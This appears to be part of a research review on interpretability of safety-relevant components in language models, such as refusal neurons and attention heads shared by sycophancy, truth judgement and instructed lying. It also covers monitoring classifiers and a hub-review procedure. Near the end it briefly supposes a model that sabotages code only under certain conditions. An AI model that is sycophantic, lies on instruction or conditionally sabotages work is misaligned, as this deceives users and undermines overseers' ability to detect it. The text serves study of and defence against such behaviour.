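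In *NeST*, Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on each layer to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts, and kept the neurons whose classifier weights were unusually large and positive. The neurons selected using two different sets of harmful prompts overlapped by 90.2% on average. This is much higher than the overlaps in the ten-dataset study, but it compares only two sets. Behrouzi and colleagues also used the same harmless prompts both times, which probably increased the overlap. A neuron can also help a classifier recognise harmful prompts even if the model doesn't use it to refuse them.

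### Keeping the neurons that safety and utility share

*NeuronTune* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) kept the shared neurons. It scored neurons for safety with a calculation much like EAP-IG. The two inputs were a harmful question and the same question with a misleading prompt added, and the output was the probability of a safe answer. It scored neurons for utility with harmless questions and good answers.

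Pan and colleagues selected between 500 and 2,000 neurons of each kind and found that 64 to 104 were on both lists. The largest overlap is only about 5% of a list of 2,000, but two random lists of that length would share only about nine of Llama-3.1-8B's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons. They conclude that the two roles are "not fully separable".

Their overlap is still tiny compared with the 91% to 95% that Zhang and colleagues found. The scoring methods probably account for much of the difference. Zhang and colleagues measured everything a neuron contributes to a prompt, so neurons needed for all text rank high on both lists. Pan and colleagues measured the response to one change in the prompt, which cancels contributions that stay the same. They also scored neurons in MLP layers, where Wei and colleagues had found safety and utility less entangled than in attention layers. How much of a safety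 mechanism a filter removes may therefore depend at least as much on the scoring method as on the model.

Pan and colleagues gave every selected neuron an adjustable strength and trained these strengths for safety and usefulness together. For a shared neuron, the two goals conflict, and its strength usually ends up close to its original value. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the method raised the refusal rate for harmful questions with misleading prompts from 11% to 50%. Refusals of harmless questions rose only from 2% to 3%, while accuracy on MMLU fell from 64% to 61%. Pan and colleagues did not compare the method with a version that discarded the shared neurons, so we don't know how much keeping them helped.

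### Protecting a region that nobody can locate exactly

Researchers often look for a safety region so that they can freeze it and prevent later training for other purposes from altering it. In *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) ranked weights by how much they estimated a typical change to each would affect the safety of the model's answers, without subtracting utility weights. They froze the highest-ranked weights and trained the rest on new tasks. Safety declined by no more than 1% after 1,000 training steps. Earlier studies disagree about whether freezing a region preserves safety, so this result may not carry over to other methods or longer training.

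An imperfect region can still be useful for this purpose. Freezing a general component by mistake makes later training somewhat less flexible, but failing to freeze a component that refusals need could defeat the protection. Subtracting utility components is therefore risky here, for the same reason that Vinceti and colleagues recommend a loose list of essential genes for screening out toxic drug targets.

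It would also make sense to freeze every component found with any of several datasets, not just those found with all of them. For SafeNeuron in Llama-2-7B-Chat, an overlap of 0.62 means that the combined region is only about 1.6 times as large as the common core. After subtraction, the combined region is about six times as large as the remaining core, so the choice between freezing the region and freezing the core matters much more after filtering the list.

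## Examining hubs for safety-relevant signals before discarding them

A filter removes a component because many tasks depend on it, regardless of what it contributes to each one. An attention head that scores high on refusal, translation and arithmetic may do something different in each. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) points out that ablation can show that a head is important without showing which function it serves. Before discarding a hub, a safety researcher can look at what it adds to the residual stream under the conditions that matter for safety.

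### Several directions in one head

A direction is a line in activation space along which a model represents some distinction, such as true against false. Researchers usually estimate it by running $N$ pairs of prompts that differ in that respect and averaging the differences in activation:

$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(a_i^{+} - a_i^{-}\big)$$

The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if perpendicular and −1 if opposite. In this invented example, a head's output has only two dimensions.

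| Contrast | Change in the head's output | Size of change | Cosine with first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statement against true one | (3, 0) | 3 | 1 |
| User is wrong against user is right | (2.4, 1.8) | 3 | 0.8 |
| Agreeing against disagreeing with an opinion | (0, 3) | 3 | 0 |

A score based on the size of the change would rank the head equally high for false statements, mistaken users and opinions, making it look like a hub. The cosines show that its responses to the first two are similar, but its response to opinions is unrelated to them.

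A researcher can also split the head's weights into simpler parts. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) did this with singular value decomposition, which rewrites a weight matrix as a sum of parts that each read one direction and write another. They trained a mask to keep as few parts as possible while preserving the output of GPT-2 small. On indirect object identification, keeping about 9% of the parts gave 70% accuracy, compared with 79% for the full model.

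One of the heads that copy the right name has several parts with different functions. One part separates names from actions, with average activations of +3.5 for words like "Mary" and −4.4 for words like "gave". Another picks out names, especially on their first mention. The strongest part responds almost only to the first token of any text, and similar parts occur in other heads whatever the task. A single head can therefore combine a general function with task-specific ones. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established what each part causes, and they tested only one small model.

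### Heads shared by sycophancy and judgements of truth

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) reports the most detailed search for a safety-relevant signal in shared heads, covering twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. In the sycophancy task, a user proposes a right or wrong answer to a trivia question and asks whether it is correct. In the task Pandey calls factual lying, the model only judges whether a statement is true. In instructed lying, the prompt tells the model to assert a falsehood. The tasks use different trivia questions, so the same facts cannot produce the overlap in heads.

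Pandey scores each head by how much its contribution to the residual stream changes between the two conditions of a task:

$$w = \big\lVert W_O\,(\bar v^{+} - \bar v^{-}) \big\rVert_2$$

Here $\bar v^{+}$ and $\bar v^{-}$ are the head's average outputs in the two conditions, before the matrix $W_O$ converts them into a contribution to the stream. For a model with $N$ heads, Pandey compares the top $K = \lceil\sqrt{N}\rceil$ heads for each task. Two random lists of that length would share $K^2/N$ heads on average, which is about one head for each model. The table covers the seven models with results for instructed lying.

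| Model | Heads | Top heads ($K$) | Shared by sycophancy and truth judgement | Shared by sycophancy and instructed lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 208 | 15 | 13 | 6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 672 | 26 | 16 | 7 |
| Mistral-7B | 1,024 | 32 | 24 | 11 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1,024 | 32 | 23 | 20 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,152 | 34 | 25 | 25 |
| Phi-4 | 1,600 | 40 | 16 | 10 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5,120 | 72 | 51 | 26 |

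Across the twelve models, sycophancy and truth judgement shared 40% to 87% of their top heads, with a median of 67%. This fraction is a better measure than the ratio of the overlap to chance, which favours large models. The overlap expected by chance is always about one head, so the ratio cannot exceed roughly $\sqrt{N}$. Qwen2.5-72B's overlap is 47 times chance and Gemma-2-2B's is only 12 times, although Gemma shares a larger fraction of its top heads.

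The important heads for different tasks might overlap only because they cluster in the same layers. Pandey tested this by shuffling the head labels within each layer 10,000 times in eight models, and the real overlap remained significant in all of them.

Hubs would make any two lists overlap more than chance, so comparing the overlap across tasks is more informative than comparing it with chance. Tasks that involve judging correctness overlapped at 12 to 25 times chance, and unrelated tasks such as sentiment at 4 to 7 times. In Gemma-2-2B, Pandey replaced the truth judgements with factual questions that still required judging correctness, and the overlap stayed at 13 of 15 heads. When the questions no longer required that judgement, the overlap fell to 5. About a third of the list therefore recurs on a task that doesn't involve correctness, and most of the rest seems to belong to a family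 of related tasks.

By the same standard, the evidence for instructed lying is weak in the two Gemma models in the table. Their overlaps of 6 and 7 heads are 5.5 and 7 times what chance would produce, and these ratios are no higher than those for unrelated tasks.

The measured overlap also depends on how heads are scored. Pandey repeated the ranking in three smaller models by patching one head at a time. Sycophancy and truth judgement still shared 10 of the top 15 heads in Gemma-2-2B and 11 of 15 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. In Llama-3.1-8B they shared only 3 of 15, more than the 0.2 expected by chance but far fewer than the 21 of 32 found with the original score.

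### Tracing connections between the heads

Two tasks can use the same heads but connect them differently. Path patching tests this by changing what one head sends to one later head, or directly to the output, while leaving its other effects alone. Pandey measured 275 such connections in Gemma-2-2B and found a correlation of 0.993 between their effects on sycophancy and on truth judgements. Over the 216 connections common to all three tasks, the correlations ranged from 0.973 to 0.996. In Phi-4, a model from another laboratory, they ranged from 0.988 to 0.995.

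These results are stronger evidence of a common mechanism than the overlap is, and they include instructed lying. But a few very strong connections can produce a high correlation, and a true hub's strongest connections might be strong on every task. Measuring the same connections on a sentiment task would show how much of the correlation is specific to judging correctness.

### Silencing the shared heads

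When Pandey zeroed the 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B, the model agreed with mistaken users 81% of the time instead of 28%. Its accuracy at judging statements barely changed, from 69% to 70%. Pandey concludes that the heads control whether the model defers to the user rather than its knowledge. They apparently carry a signal that the user is wrong, and without it the model tends to agree.

The next table shows how much the model's preference for agreeing changes, in logits, when heads are zeroed. The comparison heads are random heads with equally large output weights.

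| Model | Shared heads | Comparison heads |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | +3.91 | +0.61 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.45 | +0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | −1.64 | −0.01 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | +8.47 | +2.98 |
| Phi-4 | +0.99 | −0.56 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +4.60 | +0.17 |

The shared heads have larger effects in every model, though only slightly in Mistral-7B. Zeroing them made Qwen3-8B less sycophantic by 61 percentage points, the opposite of the effect in Gemma. Qwen3-8B's accuracy at judging statements was 50% both before and after, which is about chance, so this result is not evidence that the model kept its knowledge.

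Evidence that the heads are necessary is weaker in the largest models. In Llama-3.1-70B, replacing the outputs of the 57 shared heads with their averages raised sycophancy by 3.5 points, with a confidence interval from −10 to +17. Copying in their activations from prompts where the user was right restored 13% of the difference between the two conditions, compared with 0.7% for random heads. The heads carry part of the signal, but most of the difference must depend on something else.

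Pandey suggests that other components take over when these heads, about 1% of the total, are missing. That is plausible, but showing it would require removing those other components as well. In Llama-3.3-70B, averaging raised sycophancy by only 3 points, which Pandey attributes to the low starting rate of 3.5%. This is less convincing, because a rate that low leaves plenty of room for an increase.

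The strongest result at 70 billion parameters comes from removing the sycophancy direction from the residual stream of Llama-3.3-70B, which raised sycophancy by 27 points. But this intervention removes the signal no matter which component wrote it, so the result is evidence about the direction more than about the heads.

### Opinions use some of the same heads

Pandey also tested agreement with opinions that have no correct answer, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza. In five models, the number of heads that ranked high on all three of sycophancy, truth judgements and opinions was 51 to 1,755 times what chance would give. These multiples overstate the overlap with opinions because they ignore how many heads the sycophancy and truth lists already share. In Gemma-2-2B, all three lists share four heads, which is 51 times the 0.08 expected from three random lists. But the first two lists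 share 13 heads, and a random third list would include about one of them. Four is roughly four times that, about the same as for unrelated tasks. In Llama-3.3-70B, however, the opinion list included 29 of the 51 heads shared by the first two lists, where chance would give fewer than one.

The direction for opinions was nearly perpendicular to the one for factual correctness, with an absolute cosine below 0.14. For sycophancy and truth judgements, the cosine averaged over the top 20 heads ranged from 0.43 to 0.81 across models. Individual heads varied widely, from −0.27 to 0.80 in Qwen3-8B, so some shared heads write nearly unrelated or opposed signals for the two tasks.

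Cosines, like overlaps, should be compared with a baseline. Pandey shuffled the condition labels and recalculated the directions in the residual stream. In Llama-3.1-8B, 5% of the shuffled pairs had cosines above 0.38, so the real value of 0.44 is only a little higher than noise can produce. In Gemma-2-2B, the corresponding threshold was 0.50 and the real value was 0.66.

SAE latents show a similar pattern. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, sycophancy and truth judgements shared 41 of their top 100 latents, while sycophancy and sentiment shared 24. The tasks may overlap partly because they all involve evaluating a statement in some respect.

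*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports a comparable pattern for ordinary tasks. Two styles of prompt for the same task shared, on average, 73% of a class of heads that represent the task, and the shared heads produced the same output for both styles. When different tasks use the same head, its outputs often differ between tasks.

### Roles that change with the task

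A head can also respond to different information depending on the task. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, gave models three facts about a small network: whether it has a link from A to B, from B to C and from A to C. One instruction asked whether the first two links form a path, and another asked whether the direct link from A to C exists. The facts stayed the same, so any change in the heads came from the task.

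To measure the influence of component $i$ on a later component $j$, they shifted the output of $i$ by two standard deviations in each direction and recorded the response $z_j$:

$$I_{ij} = \frac{z_j^{+} - z_j^{-}}{2\delta}, \qquad \delta = 2$$

In the smallest of five models, changing the instruction raised one head's influence on another from 0.011 to 0.024 and lowered the first head's influence on a third component. A connection measured on one task may therefore be much stronger or weaker on another.

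In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, they then changed the task without changing the text. The written instruction asked about the first fact, but at an early layer they added a vector representing the instruction to read the second. On all 512 prompts where the two facts required different answers, the models gave the answer that matched the second fact. The same heads now responded mainly to the second fact, whose share of one Gemma head's response rose by 97 percentage points.

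Restoring either of two selected heads to its original output reversed only 0.6% to 1.6% of the change in the answer. These heads reflect the new task but contribute little to it individually. Mohapatra and Bassett also found that influence changed more between tasks than importance for the answer did, but this held in only two of four models when they excluded a point in the residual stream and compared heads alone. They also used artificial tasks and selected only a few components in each model.

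A head that suppresses the right answer on one task can support it on another. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Wang, 2026) studied Pythia models that had to infer a labelling rule from four examples. Some heads supported the right label and others suppressed it. In Pythia-410M, removing the supporting heads lowered the log-probability of the right label relative to the wrong one by 0.25, and removing the suppressing heads raised it by 0.29. Removing both left it unchanged, so a researcher who ablated the whole group would have concluded that it did nothing. On an antonym task, the same suppressing heads supported the right answer, and removing them lowered its logit by 1.56. The models were right only 55% to 61% of the time on the labelling tasks, so these heads may behave differently in a model that has mastered the rule.

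*Representations in Motion* (2026) found that the direction for factuality tends to rotate when a prompt tells the model to lie. A researcher who estimates that direction only from honest answers could check a hub against the wrong direction and conclude that it carries no relevant signal.

### Contextual entrainment, where the shared heads are the target

After reading "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is", a model becomes more likely to continue with "Tokyo". This tendency to repeat words from the prompt, even when they are wrong, is called contextual entrainment. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) traced it to attention heads and described them as specific to each relation, such as country and capital, with some overlap between relations.

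*From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* revised that account in October 2026. For each of 19 relations, it searched for the 80 heads in Llama-3.1-8B whose removal best restored the model's preference for the right answer over the distracting one. It also ran a search over all the relations together. A recovery of 1 means that removing the heads exactly cancels the distractor's effect, and a higher value means that removing them more than cancels it.

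| Heads removed | Average recovery |
|---|---|
| Found by the search over all relations | 1.46 |
| Found by searching the same relation | 1.40 |
| Found by searching similar relations, without the shared heads | 0.96 |
| Rarely found by single-relation searches | 0.08 |

Each single-relation search found an average of 33 of the 80 shared heads, compared with six expected by chance. Of the 80, 75 appeared in at least one of these searches, but this is weaker evidence because 19 random lists of 80 heads would include about 63 of them. Family-specific and relation-specific heads also contributed, so the original account was more incomplete than wrong.

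Removing the shared heads did little harm when there was no distractor. The right answer was among the model's top three 84% of the time, compared with 83% for the intact model and 79% on average after removing relation-specific heads. On harder tasks that require using the context, top-ten accuracy fell from 67% to 61%. A filter that discarded heads common to many relations would have excluded the better target for an edit and kept the relation-specific heads, whose removal does more damage to ordinary answers.

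Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, reached a compatible result for whole sentences. They called a head shared if at least 8 of 16 relation searches selected it. Switching off 2% to 4% of heads reduced entrainment without hurting the models' performance.

These heads are shared within one kind of behaviour, so a panel made up only of that behaviour would mislabel them as hubs. Similarly, *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) calls the two heads with the strongest sycophancy signal in one layer hubs because they were about equally active in all three types of sycophancy studied. They might be quite specific when compared with tasks that don't involve sycophancy.

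### A procedure for reviewing hubs

A review of hubs can follow these steps:

1. Keep the hubs on a separate list, with their scores on every task and the method that produced them. Check that the code really alters one head. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) warns that a natural way of writing it zeroes part of the layer's output after the layer has already mixed its heads together.
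2. Choose contrasts that differ in one safety-relevant condition, such as a user who is right or wrong, an instruction to be honest or to lie, or a harmful or harmless question about the same subject. Add an unrelated contrast in the same format.
3. For each hub and contrast, record the average change in output as a vector. Compare its size with the changes obtained after shuffling the condition labels, so that heads with large outputs don't automatically come first.
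4. Calculate the cosines between contrasts, again with shuffled labels as a baseline. Estimate each direction separately under every instruction of interest.
5. Alter only the direction, not the whole hub, and measure the effect on each task with its sign.
6. Trace connections for the hubs that pass, and compare them with the same connections on the unrelated task.
7. Repeat the result on new prompts, and compare it with random directions in the same hub and with other components of the same type and layer.
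8. State which components, contrasts and token positions the review left out.

For step 5, let $a$ be the hub's output, $\bar a$ its average and $\hat d$ the direction scaled to length 1. The experimenter replaces $a$ with

$$a' = a - \big((a - \bar a)^{\top}\hat d\,\big)\,\hat d$$

This holds the hub's output at its average along $\hat d$ and leaves the rest of the hub's contribution unchanged. If the model becomes more sycophantic but translates as well as before, the hub contains a signal that affects sycophancy and isn't needed for translation. Ablating the whole hub would have damaged translation too.

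The last step is important because most reviews will cover only part of the network. A review limited to heads would miss the MLP blocks, which dominate the shared cores that Li and Subramani found. For example, when Pandey tested 16 MLP blocks in Qwen2.5-72B, removing one late block changed the preference for agreeing by 4.7 logits but hardly affected what the shared heads wrote along the sycophancy direction. For blocks, steps 3 to 5 are best applied to individual neurons.

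### The case for filtering

Reviewing every hub takes time and will produce false leads. Testing 20 hubs on 10 contrasts takes 200 tests, of which about ten would pass a 5% threshold by chance. Signals are also easy to find in hubs because hubs respond to so much. A safety contrast usually changes the wording or subject too, and a general component will respond to those changes.

One overlap in Pandey's results was clearly misleading. In Gemma-3-27B, sycophancy and truth judgements shared 8 of their top 15 heads, about 70 times the overlap expected by chance, but the average cosine similarity over the top 20 was only 0.06. Heads in the first layer had outputs about 100 times as large as those in other layers, which put them at the top of both lists regardless of their function. Filtering them out would have been right for this comparison.

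Filtering also makes interventions safer. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing a single universal head did far more general damage than removing the five mathematics heads that Bair and colleagues had left after filtering. A researcher with a limited budget who wants a usable edit has good reason to start with the filtered list.

### Weighing false leads against missed mechanisms

Whether to review a hub depends on what each mistake would cost. Let $p$ be the probability that the hub is part of a mechanism of interest, $s$ the chance that the review would find it, and $L$ the loss from missing it. Let $c$ be the cost of the review, $f$ the chance of a false alarm and $F$ the cost of following one up. The review is worthwhile if

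$$p\,s\,L > c + (1-p)\,f\,F$$

Suppose $p$ is 2%, $s$ is 50%, the review takes 2 hours, and a false alarm has a 5% chance and wastes 40 hours. The right-hand side is then about 4 hours, so the review is worthwhile if missing the mechanism would be as bad as losing more than about 400 hours. A student looking for an interesting neuron can skip the review, but a company deciding whether to deploy a model that might deceive its users should do it even if $p$ is much smaller. Nobody has good estimates of $p$ or $s$, so the formula is mainly useful for seeing how the answer depends on the stakes.

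| Purpose | Cost of a false lead | Cost of a missed mechanism | Treatment of hubs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Wasted time and an irrelevant part in the account | An account that leaves out something the behaviour needs | Keep the hubs and describe what the task takes from them |
| Editing | Damage to other abilities | An edit that fails or that the model can bypass | Filter first, then try single directions within hubs |
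| Monitoring | False alarms | Harmful behaviour that goes unnoticed | Use any signal that works on new data |
| Safety claim | Delay and extra testing | False reassurance | Review the hubs, or limit the claim to what the review covered |

A monitor only reads activations, so it can safely use a component that also serves other tasks. Pandey trained a classifier on sycophancy and used it to recognise false statements. Its AUROC, the chance of ranking a false statement above a true one, was 0.83 to 0.85 in three models but 0.61 in a fourth. Pandey thinks a practical monitor would need an AUROC of about 0.9 and few false alarms.

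In two other tests, training against sycophancy reduced it by 93% and 46% but hardly affected the classifier. A signal in shared heads can therefore persist after training reduces the behaviour that led researchers to it. If the signal proved accurate enough for monitoring, discarding the heads as too general would be a mistake.

A general component can still be the right target for editing if some condition makes it unusually important, as the loss of MTAP does for PRMT5.

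### Whether dangerous mechanisms concentrate in hubs

Several studies show that safety-relevant behaviour shares components with other behaviour. Pandey found that sycophancy and truth judgements share heads in every model tested, and the regions that researchers identify as responsible for safety overlap with those for general usefulness. A component that many tasks use may therefore still be relevant to safety.

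None of these studies shows that dangerous mechanisms are more common in hubs than elsewhere. Most of Pandey's shared heads in Gemma-2-2B may not be hubs, since they look more like a subroutine for judging correctness. Sycophancy and lying are also convenient to study because researchers can easily write pairs of prompts for them. A rarer behaviour, such as sabotaging code only under certain conditions, might depend on a few components that hardly any other task uses. Those components would score low on most tasks, so a review of hubs would miss them.

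To test the claim, researchers could train several models to have a known harmful behaviour, find the components it depends on, and compare hubs with other components of the same type, layer and output size. They would have to run the same number of contrasts on both groups. If 6 of 20 hubs and 5 of 20 matched components contributed to the behaviour, there would be no sign that hubs were more likely to contribute. If 12 hubs and 2 matched components contributed, and the difference recurred for other behaviours, it would make sense to search hubs first.
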